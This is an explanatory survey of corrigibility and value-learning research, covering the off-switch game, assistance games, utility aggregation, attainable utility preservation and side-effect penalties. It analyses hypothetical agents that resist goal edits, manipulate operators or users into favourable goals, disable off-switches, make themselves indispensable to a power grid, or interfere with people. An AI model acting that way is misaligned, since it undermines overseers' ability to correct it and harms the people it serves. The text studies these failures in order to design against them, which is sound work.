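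Making a process unriggable is not enough either. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play white or black in a chess game, depending on a coin flip, with the goal that its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the goal, so that its own side should lose, without changing which side it plays. "White wins" and "black wins" remain equally likely to be its goal, but the agent still reverses it because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

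Mathematically, one can rewrite any unriggable process as an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same behaviour, but this may require different goals. For the child in the middle row, the rewritten process would assign the goal "one and a half times banker minus half of doctor" to a world in which both parents would say "banker". Neither parent would ever give that goal as an answer, so a designer who starts from a list of answers people might give would not have included it.

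A more practical repair is to define the goal by a situation the agent cannot affect. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the note itself. If it is told to maximise what someone *would have written* if nobody had turned the agent on, forging the note gains it nothing. In the grid, the researchers defined the goal as whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. Agents given this goal went directly for the stethoscope when both parents would have said "doctor".

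An uninfluenceable learning process can still leave an agent with a reason to manipulate people. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* described an agent that is certain from the start that its goal is to make its teacher smile. It can't influence which goal it has, but it has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat tampering with a reward function and tampering with its inputs as separate problems that need different design principles. The definitions of riggable and uninfluenceable learning address only how the agent gets its goal.

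### Averaging over present and future goals

A value learner treats its eventual goal as the right one, which it has to discover. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew starts from a different problem, that of people whose values will simply change, such as someone deciding whether to adopt a child. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that they maximise expected utility using a weighted average of their past, present and future utilities. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this to AI. Goldstein, in *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI*, leaves out past goals, so with one present and one future goal the agent maximises

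V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × [α₀ U₀(s) + α₁ U₁(s)]

Here s is a way things might turn out, U₀ is the present goal, U₁ is the goal the agent will have in s, and the weights α₀ and α₁ add up to 1.

Suppose an agent has made 500 paperclips. It will make 500 more if it refuses an edit, or 500 staples if it accepts. Goldstein's version of the staple goal gives 10 points per staple, as in the last row below, but the same calculation works for a goal that gives only one.

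| Choice | Score by the present goal | Score by the later goal | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the edit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accept, with 1 point per staple | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Accept, with 10 points per staple | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

The agent accepts the edit only if a staple is worth more than 3 points, so the operators have to make the edit worth accepting. Goldstein calls this "sweetening" and makes it one of two conditions for corrigibility. The other is that the agent trusts the operators to deliver the goal they promised.

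An agent that responds to bribes also has a reason to seek them. It could stop making paperclips and try to get a goal that awards 10 points for each paperclip, either by rewriting itself or by manipulating its operators. This is the hedonistic agent's problem, reduced only by the weight the agent gives its present goal.

Pettigrew discusses a human version of the problem, in which Aneri is choosing between conservation work and police work. She values conservation work at 6 and will continue to do so. She values police work at 2 now, but would come to value it at 18 if she joined the police, because people tend to adopt the values of their profession. She should join if her future self gets a weight above one quarter, since the two jobs are equal at that weight (¾ × 2 + ¼ × 18 = 6). By the same reasoning, someone in an oppressive society might do best to learn to like oppression, even if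 they could have reduced it. Pettigrew therefore gives a future self less weight the further its values are from the present ones.

Goldstein adapts this remedy by choosing weights that leave the agent indifferent to the edit. If a staple is worth 10 points, the staple goal gets a weight of 1/9, because 8/9 × 500 + 1/9 × 5,000 = 1,000. If a staple is worth 100 points, the weight falls to 1/99. This removes the reward for sweetening, but the scheme still relies on sweetening, because no choice of weights can make the agent indifferent to an ordinary staple goal worth one point per staple. Any weighted average of 500 and 500 is 500, not 1,000. The right weights also depend on how much of each product the agent expects to make, so the designer would have to recalculate them for each new goal and each new choice.

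Goldstein's second proposal is to penalise effort. The agent would count future goals only when it evaluates actions that take little effort, perhaps measured by the computing power they use. Accepting an edit offered by the operators is easy, so the agent would judge it by the average. Planning to manipulate them takes more effort, so the agent would judge that by its present goal alone and lose its incentive to do so. Goldstein acknowledges that an agent might still engage in constant "low grade manipulation", taking easy actions that each slightly raise the chance of a more rewarding goal, and suggests using both penalties together. The bigger weakness is probably that persuasion becomes easier as an agent becomes more capable. For an agent that understands its operators well, a misleading sentence might take no more computing power than an honest one.

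### Learning a goal and being given one

Some philosophers hold that people's values are really beliefs about what is objectively valuable. Pettigrew rejects this view but explains what would follow from it. Effie is 20 and thinks it equally likely that an army career is truly worth 9 or 1, so its expected value to her is 5. By the time she is 30, she will be 90% sure one way or the other and will value the career at 8.2 or 1.8. At 20, she considers both outcomes equally likely, so the value she expects to give the career at 30 is also 5. She therefore gets the same answer whether she uses her present values or her expectation of her future ones, as conservation of expected ethics requires.

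Fernando's values change in a different way. He would like to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. If that change came from discovering what is truly valuable, he should change his mind today. Pettigrew thinks he need not, and compares him to someone who has just taken magic mushrooms and knows that in ten minutes they will believe they are floating in outer space, which gives them no reason to believe it now.

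If operators switch an agent's goal from paperclips to staples after studying what their customers need, the edit is good evidence about which goal was right. If they switch because the agent frightened them with a false report on the paperclip market, the edit is mostly evidence of the agent's own influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* formally models this second kind of change: a person has one of a family of reward functions, and the AI's actions can affect which one. If a designer treats every edit as evidence about the right goal, the agent has a reason to influence its operators to make edits it favours.

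How strong that reason is depends on two quantities. Suppose the agent can raise the probability of a staple edit by δ, at the expense of paperclips, and can expect to score V_s if it ends up with the staple goal and V_p if it keeps the paperclip goal. The attempt gains it

δ × (V_s − V_p)

If V_s is 5,000 and V_p is 1,000, each percentage point of probability is worth 40 points, and the agent would sacrifice up to that many to influence its operators. An edit model is harmless only if the agent cannot shift the probabilities or would score the same whichever goal it received. As the chess example shows, this has to hold in each situation the agent might face, not only on average.

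Uninfluenceable learning makes δ zero, but it conflicts with the purpose of an edit. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it is running will "almost certainly be riggable". Operators usually decide to edit an agent because of something it has done, so its actions affect their decision. An agent that follows what they would have wanted if they had never turned it on avoids this problem, but it ignores everything they learned from watching it work.

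The alternative is to make V_s and V_p equal. Goldstein's weights do this for goals that the designer has listed and scored in advance. Armstrong's 2015 paper adapts utility indifference to changes of goal. Utility indifference doesn't need a list of scored goals, but an indifferent agent would still choose option C and destroy Staples United.

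## Which goals do assistance games and reward-uncertainty methods allow for?

Dewey's value learner works out its goal from whatever it happens to observe. An assistance game adds a second player, a human who knows the goal from the start and can act so as to reveal it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard definition. The game consists of:

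- S, a set of states of the world
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions
- Θ, a set of reward parameters, where each θ in the set stands for one possible goal
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), a reward that counts equally for both players
- P₀(s₀, θ), a joint prior over starting states and goals, which both players know
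- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards

The game starts with a state and a goal drawn at random from P₀. The human sees both, but the robot sees only the state. The human and robot then act, observe each other's action, and move to the next state. Because they share the same reward, the robot has a reason to learn the goal and the human has a reason to teach it.

This definition makes three assumptions about the goal. First, the true goal always comes from Θ, so the learning problem is realizable. Second, the goal is "static", meaning it is the same at the last step as at the first. Third, the human knows exactly what it is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses almost the same definition ten years later. Operators who will want staples next year but don't know it yet violate the second assumption and probably the third.

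### An infinite set that leaves out thumbtacks

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with paperclips and staples. The human makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ can be any number from 0 to 1 and has a uniform prior.

Suppose the robot expects to see two staples if θ is below a third, two paperclips if it is above two thirds, and one of each otherwise. If it sees two staples, its belief about θ becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Since it will learn nothing more, it should act as though θ were 1/6, like an agent with a frozen mixture of goals. Making 90 staples is then worth 75, compared with 50 for the even split and 15 for the paperclips.

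The human can do better by teaching. Someone who only wanted the best two items would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. If θ is 0.49, one of each is worth 1, which is 0.02 less than two staples. But if the robot responds to the mixed pair by making 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, the human gains 4.1, far more than the 0.02 lost. By the same arithmetic, the human should make the mixed pair whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

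This Θ contains infinitely many goals, and the prior covers all of them, but each goal assigns value only to paperclips and staples, at nonnegative rates that add up to 1. No value of θ represents a preference for thumbtacks, for fewer staples, or for up to a thousand staples and no more. A designer could add parameters for all three preferences, but only after thinking of them.

### Deferring requires a goal that objects

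*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) represents each possible goal as a single number, U, which is the value to the human of an action the robot could take. The robot can take the action, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Being off is worth 0. The robot has a probability distribution over U. The human knows U and, if rational, lets the robot proceed whenever U is at least 0.

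Let Δ be the expected utility of waiting minus that of the robot's best alternative. The off-switch theorem has two parts, both for a rational human:

1. Δ is never negative, so waiting is always among the best options.
2. If the robot gives positive probability both to U > 0 and to U < 0, then Δ is positive, and waiting is the only best option.

The proof comes down to one line:

Δ = min { P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

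The first term is the benefit of waiting rather than switching off, which comes from letting good actions go ahead. The second is the benefit of waiting rather than acting at once, which comes from stopping bad actions.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the theorem with a hotel booking. Neth, who doubts that real agents would defer so reliably, works through the figures in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its utility to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking it at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more because it avoids a 40% chance of a stay worth −20 on average.

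If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If it is 0 to 100, both are worth 50, so Rob gains nothing by asking. The first part of the theorem still holds, but if asking had even a slight downside, Rob would book without asking.

The second part therefore depends on the support, because Rob asks only if at least one goal in its set gives this particular booking a negative utility. Suppose Rob's goals for Alice are all about comfort, location and breakfast, and the hotel is excellent on all three. Then no goal in the set gives the booking a negative utility, and Rob doesn't ask. Alice refuses to give money to the hotel's chain because it fired her sister, but none of Rob's goals can express that.

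Making the robot generally less certain is not a good substitute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who knows how much customers' preferences vary and a robot that gets a noisy reading of each customer's preference. Extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait. But the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule would give, and the more actions it had to choose from, the more usefulness it lost for the same incentive to wait. How to design priors that favour deferring is an open question, according to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025).

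Even a goal that has positive probability may have too little of it. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure and have so far stacked two. The robot considers two designs. Design X needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. Design Y needs nothing more on top. The human wants Y and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the human builds as if alone reasons that everyone who wants Y would do this, but so would half of those who want X. If it gave Y a probability of b beforehand, it now gives it

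2b / (1 + b)

A 30% prior on Y rises to only 46%, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes X. It would also have completed X if the human had put a block on top. When the prior on Y is below one third, the human cannot get the robot to build Y.

The proposed remedy is to have the robot assume that the human chooses blocks in order to be understood. Someone who wanted X would have built upwards to avoid confusion, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that the human wants Y. Under specified conditions, this lets the human convey any goal in the set in one step, however small its prior. A building game with two designs is an easy case, but it shows that a better model of the human can partly substitute for a prior.

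### A written goal as evidence

Designers often write a reward function that leaves something out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot should treat the written function as evidence about the reward the designers intended, and interpret it in light of the environment they had in mind.

Their reward functions are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps a robot takes on grass. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, w* the intended weights, and M̃ the training environment. They assume that

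P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × the expected reward, by w*, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃)

A designer is more likely to write weights that work well in training, and β measures how good the designer is at this. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of intended weights, given the written ones.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, and the maps she tests the robot on have none. The robot would have behaved the same on those maps whatever weight she had given lava, so her written reward is no evidence of how she values lava, and the robot should remain as unsure about that as it was before.

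An agent that maximises expected reward would not use this insight. If lava is equally likely to be worth 5 or −5, its average is 0, and the robot takes the short cut through it. The researchers' robot instead samples possible weights and picks the path that does best under the worst of them. On maps with 5% lava, it reliably avoided the lava in the simplest version of the experiment, where a robot that took Alice's reward literally would drive through it. The same caution would also make it avoid good things whose value it was unsure of, such as a giant pot of gold.

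Planning for the worst case also brings back the problem of the missing zero point. If one option scores zero under every set of weights, the robot will choose it unless another option scores above zero under all of them. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the robot's average behaviour in training worked best in their tests.

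Even if Alice forgets about lava, the robot's designer must allow for it to some extent. In the simplest version, the robot has a lava detector, and only the weight on its signal is unknown. The researchers then removed the detector and gave the robot 50 numerical readings for each patch of ground. It still avoided lava when Alice had fitted her reward directly to those readings, since some weights that agreed with her reward on familiar ground would penalise lava. It did worse when her reward relied on a classifier that sorted all ground into dirt, grass or target.

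The method needs a prior that gives weight to something close to the true reward, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that this condition probably fails if the features are colour values. For example, suppose the target is pure yellow, grass is pure green and lava is pure red, and the reward is a weighted sum of the red, green and blue in each patch. Yellow is red plus green, so the reward for the target has to equal the reward for lava plus the reward for grass. If lava and grass are both bad, the target must be bad too, so no choice of weights can express what Alice wants, and more evidence won't help.

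### More than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses

For years, assistance games had very few goals, partly because of how researchers solved them. In the 2016 method, an imaginary coordinator gives the human a rule that assigns one action to every possible goal. With three actions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such rules for ten goals and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows the goal. Even so, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, report that earlier games had fewer than twenty goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

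In one assistance game, an assistant helps someone build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Each position holds one of ten block types, counting air. A goal is a complete plan that gives the right block for every position, and the game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the structure closer to the plan and loses 1 point if it moves the structure further away.

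The prior came from houses that people had built when asked to make any house they liked. The researchers shrank larger houses to fit into 9 × 8 × 8 positions, left out those more than twice that size, and set some houses aside for testing.

An ordinary reinforcement learning method failed in this game. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, and it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on it. A neural network predicts the human's next move and which block belongs in each position, and a search procedure uses both predictions to look ahead.

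With a simulated human, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the number of actions the human needed from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built 3% and saved the human about four actions. In a study with 16 people, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They also liked how AssistanceZero responded to correction. If it had built the walls too high and the participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

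The prior is much narrower than the set of possible goals. An agent that learned only from the training houses and applied Bayes' rule exactly would give every other house a probability of zero, including all the test houses. The network avoids this by giving every block type some probability in every position, so it never rules out a house. But its predictions tended to favor the houses it had seen most recently too strongly, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for straying too far from its earlier predictions. In a smaller test, removing the penalty cut the share of the house that the assistant built from 25% to 18%.

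With 10⁴⁰⁰ goals to choose from, there are still simple requests that the game can't express:

- "Either roof will do." A goal is one plan, not a choice between two.
- "Put it anywhere." A perfect copy of the house one position to the left counts as a long list of errors.
- "Get the door right, and never mind the flowers." Every block counts the same.
- "Leave the roof to me, I enjoy it." The score depends on the structure and not on who built it.
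- "Actually, make it a barn." The plan is fixed for the whole game.

The study also made sure that participants knew exactly what they wanted, by giving each of them a house to copy.

The researchers suggest applying the method to language models. Each goal would be a description in ordinary language of a task someone might want done. One model would play the human, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, a goal could be a set of tests the code should pass. Ordinary language can express all five requests above, which would be a big improvement. But someone would still have to collect the descriptions, and how often each kind of task appears in the collection would determine the prior.

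### When the goal itself changes

None of these methods lets θ change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* does. In its model, the probability of the next state and the next θ is

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where a is the AI's action. For an agent whose operators make edits, this formula would contain the edit model.

Changing the goal θ differs from giving evidence about a fixed θ, even if the agent receives the same words in both cases. Suppose operators order the product they want nine times out of ten. An agent that starts undecided between paperclips and staples sees ten orders for paperclips. If it believes the goal is fixed, it puts the odds on paperclips at about 3.5 billion to one. If the operators then switch to wanting staples, it takes ten staple orders to bring the agent back to even odds. An agent that allows for a 1% chance that the goal changes before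 each order gets back to even odds after two staple orders, and is about 90% sure of staples after three.

In an assistance game, the human can't replace the goal θ. They can only shift the robot's beliefs about it, and can't shift them at all towards a goal with a prior of zero. The robot therefore treats a switch from paperclips to staples as evidence that the goal was staples all along, which would make the earlier paperclips a mistake. But if the operators changed the goal on Tuesday, the paperclips were right until then. Operators who edit a goal also want the edit to take effect, not to be weighed against ten old orders.

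A designer could nominally keep θ fixed by letting it stand for a whole schedule, such as "paperclips until the operators say otherwise, then whatever they say", but the result is a hedonistic agent, which has a reason to influence its operators. In the paper's example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first one loses the AI 100 points because Bob dislikes them, but it also turns him into a believer who values each further one at 100. If the AI has at least three steps left, its best policy is to convert Bob.

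Scoring everything by Bob's initial θ prevents this only if the AI meets him before he believes. If he already believes, the AI will keep him believing, and will convert him again if he ever stops. The paper compares eight ways to choose the θ used to score an outcome and finds a drawback in each.

| Objective | Which θ scores the outcome | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one the person has at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
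| Final reward | The one the person ends up with | Ignores all objections made along the way |
| Initial reward | The one the person started with | Can lock that θ in |
| Natural shifts | The one the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The one at each moment, but the AI may not affect how θ changes | Often leaves nothing to do |
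| Myopic reward | The present one, for the next step only | Still allows quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | A single "correct" one | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every θ the person could come to have | Often leaves nothing to do |

ParetoUD is the most relevant to future goals. It accepts a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reachable θ. From these policies, it picks one that can't be improved under one θ without making it worse under another.

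To apply this rule to Armstrong's four options, suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 by both goals. Options C and D are worth about minus a million by the staple goal, so both fail. Options A and B both pass, and neither is better than the other by both goals, so the rule doesn't choose between them. It excludes the disastrous options without needing probabilities for the goals or a common scale, because it only compares a goal's utilities with each other.

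It does need the set of goals, however. The paper assumes that the designer knows every reachable θ and the probabilities of moving between them, and it leaves out any θ that the person could never come to have. If the goal of making staples is missing from the set, the rule allows option C. Adding goals to be safe makes the rule stricter, because each new goal can rule out more actions. If the set includes both "as many staples as possible" and "as few as possible", the rule forbids any action that would change the expected number of staples.

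## How do methods that protect many goals at once choose those goals?

Value learners and assistance games are designed to find out which goal is right. Other methods instead keep many goals attainable, so that operators can still get what they want whichever goal they turn out to have. Researchers have used hand-picked goals, random numbers, every possible state of the world and simple value functions as the set of goals to protect. This choice largely determines what the agent will leave intact.

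### Pancakes, donuts and dogs

The AI researcher Alexander Turner calls an AI *non-obstructive* with respect to a set of goals S if switching it on doesn't lower what people can attain by any goal in S. Write A_g for the expected utility, by goal g, that people get when they pursue g as well as they actually can. The condition is

A_g(AI on) ≥ A_g(AI off) for every g in S

In Turner's example, a person decides whether to switch on an AI. If they leave it off, they can choose donuts or dogs. If they switch it on, the AI chooses, and it can also pick pancakes, which the person can't get without the AI. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes without ties.

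- An AI that always picks pancakes obstructs the four rankings that don't put pancakes first.
- An AI that always picks donuts obstructs the three that place dogs above donuts, and one that always picks dogs obstructs the other three.
- An AI that asks the person and provides the answer obstructs none, and it leaves anyone who puts pancakes first better off.

Every fixed choice obstructs at least half of the rankings. But if S contains only goals that rank pancakes first, the pancake AI is non-obstructive, even though it never takes an order.

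An AI can be non-obstructive without being corrigible, or the reverse. One AI might accept every correction but act so fast that nobody can correct it in time, which makes it obstructive. Another might refuse all correction, hide somewhere, pay back the electricity it used and destroy itself, and it would obstruct almost nothing. Non-obstruction depends on how the AI affects people's abilities, whatever it was trying to do, so it is a standard for judging designs rather than a method for building one.

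Someone still has to choose which goals go in S. Turner leaves out goals such as "nobody ever switches on an AI", which every AI obstructs, and would be glad for an AI to obstruct torturers. The comparison with "off" also needs judgement, because if another AI was going to kill everyone next year anyway, an AI that kills everyone next year has obstructed nothing. Turner addresses this by imagining people pursuing each goal by their own efforts for a limited time, such as a month.

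### What if the human has a change of mind?

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) turned non-obstruction into a theorem about shutdown. In its model, the AI acts, the human may ask it to shut down, and the AI then decides what to do. The model includes a list of changes of mind, each of which replaces the human's utility function and specifies how the human's behaviour changes as a result. The AI is non-obstructive if, after every change on the list, the outcome has at least as much expected utility as shutting the AI down.

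Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is non-obstructive for all changes of mind that leave the human vigilant exactly when it is *obedient* and *ensures vigilance*. An obedient AI always shuts down on request. An AI ensures vigilance if the human, given what they know, asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse in expectation.

This reference set is enormous, but nobody has to write it down. For any act of disobedience or lapse in vigilance, the proof constructs a change of mind that would make that act or lapse arbitrarily bad. But the theorem doesn't protect a person who loses interest in watching the AI when their goal changes.

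Knowing what people want isn't enough to pass the test. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. The two distortions cancel out, so the chatbot shuts down exactly when it should. But if the user comes to want only to be obeyed, the same behaviour is worth −1 to them, while shutdown is worth 0.

The theorem also has a loophole, because it compares carrying on with shutting down only after the AI has acted. Suppose the AI has made itself essential to a power grid, so that shutting it down now has a utility of -100 and letting it run has a utility of -50. The AI passes because carrying on is still better than shutdown, but it would fail Turner's original test, which compares running the AI with never having switched it on. Carey and Everitt close the loophole by also requiring *caution*, meaning that shutdown must have an expected utility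 of at least zero, a neutral level. However, the definitions of caution and vigilance both refer to the human's true utility function. As they acknowledge, a designer who had that function could simply tell the AI to maximise it.

### Protecting random goals

Attainable utility preservation needs no access to anyone's true goal. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent its ordinary reward R and a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, then penalise it for changing its own ability to earn them:

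R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the largest discounted total of auxiliary reward i that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s. The action ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the second sum stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

In their experiments, Turner and colleagues used auxiliary rewards that each assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. None of these rewards was meant to resemble a human goal, and the correct reward did not have to be among them. The researchers argue that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others. For example, breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase.

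The average score under random goals depends on how many final states an action closes off, but hardly at all on which ones. Suppose an agent can bring about any of n final states and, for each random goal, would choose the state with the highest number. That number is n/(n + 1) on average, or 0.99 when 99 states are within reach. An action that leaves only nine of them lowers the average to 0.90, and one that leaves a single state lowers it to 0.50. An action that closes off 50 of the 99 lowers it by only about 1%, yet the operators lose everything if the one state they wanted was among the 50.

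That weak signal was enough in small worlds, where avoiding damage cost the agent little. Turner and colleagues tested their method in five grids, each with one tempting side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner from which it can't be retrieved
- bumping into a person
- disabling an off-switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt for a reward and then putting it back
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person

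They compared the full method with variants and with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises making states harder to reach.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Penalty without looking several steps ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
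| Penalty for losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Comparison with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Comparison with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The penalty covers gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would let the agent disable its off-switch. Disabling the switch makes the agent better able to earn almost every auxiliary reward, since it earns nothing when it is off. At each step, the full method compares acting with doing nothing from then on. If it instead compared the world with what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent could take the vase off the belt, collect its reward, and then cancel the penalty by putting the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

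The default was 30 random rewards, but five were enough in the crate test. None of the five was likely to be a reward for leaving the crate alone, so the result supports the idea that abilities are correlated, at least in a grid of that size.

The penalty covers only changes in the agent's own abilities. That is suitable when operators edit the agent's goal, because the agent itself will pursue the new one. But an action that takes something from people is not penalized if it leaves the agent's options unchanged.

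### Does one arbitrary goal suffice?

Giving every state its own random number doesn't work when there are billions of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) therefore used a cruder method in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what the agent had seen into a single number, and that number became the only auxiliary reward. The researchers measured side effects by the damage to green patterns, which the agent's ordinary reward ignored.

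| Task | Side effects, compared with the same learning algorithm without the penalty | Ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a quiet world | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | higher |

One arbitrary goal did surprisingly well, and it is even more surprising that extra goals didn't help. Adding auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects in the small grids, but SafeLife agents with more than two did poorly, and the researchers couldn't say why. They suspected that the penalty might also have helped the agent learn its main task. When they replaced the trained network with a random formula, the penalty cut side effects by 48% in the world with new yellow cells but did little in the other three. An agent can also protect green patterns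 easily by disturbing less, which may not work for the things operators care about.

Turner and colleagues also prove a bound that covers every possible reward function with values between 0 and 1. If an agent can certainly get from one state to another within k steps, and back again within k steps, then moving between them changes what it can attain by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.97 and k = 3, that is 2.9 out of a maximum of 33.3. No one has to list any goals or draw them at random. But the bound is useful only for actions that the agent can undo, and many tasks require some that it can't.

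Larger designs now use attainable utility preservation as a component. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses a version of it as one of five ranked parts of an agent's utility. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out that the original method has no principled way to choose λ and gives no guarantee about how often harm will occur. They replace its auxiliary rewards with scores from a group of overseers.

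### Every state as a possible next task

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) explain that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. They give the agent extra reward for being able to complete an unknown second task, starting from wherever the first one leaves off. For example, if the first task ends with a broken vase, the agent can't complete a later task that requires putting flowers in it.

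The second task is to reach one particular state of the world, and every state is equally likely to be the target. In a world without chance, the extra reward is proportional to the average of

γⁿ

over all target states, where n is the number of steps the agent would need to reach the target. A state it can no longer reach contributes zero.

A simpler method, which gives an agent extra reward only for being able to return to its starting state, is the special case with a single future task. Once such an agent breaks an egg to make an omelet, it can't return to the start, so it has no more of that reward to lose by setting the kitchen on fire. An agent with many future tasks still has a reason to protect the kitchen.

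It also has reason to take people's food. If a person is about to eat some sushi, every future task that involves the sushi will soon be impossible, so the agent snatches it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. They prevent it with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, which represents what would have happened by default. The agent gets credit for a target only to the extent that an imaginary second agent could also reach it after following the baseline. If the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary one needs n′, the target contributes

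γ^max(n, n′)

If the agent has taken the sushi, n might be 2, but in the baseline the person has eaten it, so n′ is infinite and the target contributes nothing. The researchers prove that, in a world without chance, no policy earns more of this extra reward than the baseline. In their grid experiments, the reward for returning to the start failed to prevent side effects when the task required an irreversible action. Rewarding future tasks without a baseline led to interference, while adding a baseline avoided both side effects and interference.

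The choice of baseline remains difficult because the two options fail in different cases. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. An agent that compares its actions with doing nothing at each step has no reason to close the door once it is open, because by then the vase will break if it does nothing. They therefore run the baseline from the beginning of the task. But that kind of comparison made the agent in the conveyor belt example put its vase back on the belt, where it broke.

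Suppose the Staples United factory will burn down unless an agent awaiting an edit makes one phone call. The baseline then contains no factory, so because of the filter the agent also gets no credit for saving it, however likely the operators are to want staples next year.

Giving every state the same probability also favors some goals over others, since a model that distinguishes more kinds of staple than of paperclip will contain more staple states. Krakovna and colleagues expect simple targets to cover a wide variety of goals, because an agent that spares two vases can also do a task that needs both. That seems reasonable for vases, but it is less clear for goals about how something happens, such as a fair election, unless the description of each state includes its history.

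### Measuring how much people's choices matter

An agent could also protect goals by protecting people's power to pursue them. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a measure of this power in 2024. It averages over a fixed list of possible values, giving simpler ones more weight.

Suppose Queen Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time. Her average meal is then worth 44.5. If her orders had come from tastes drawn at random, her average meal would be worth 13.3 by her real tastes. Harms defines her power as the difference, about 31. If her servants always brought what she ordered, her power would rise to about 57. If they ignored her orders, read her mind and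 always brought pizza, her power would be zero, because her orders would not affect what she got.

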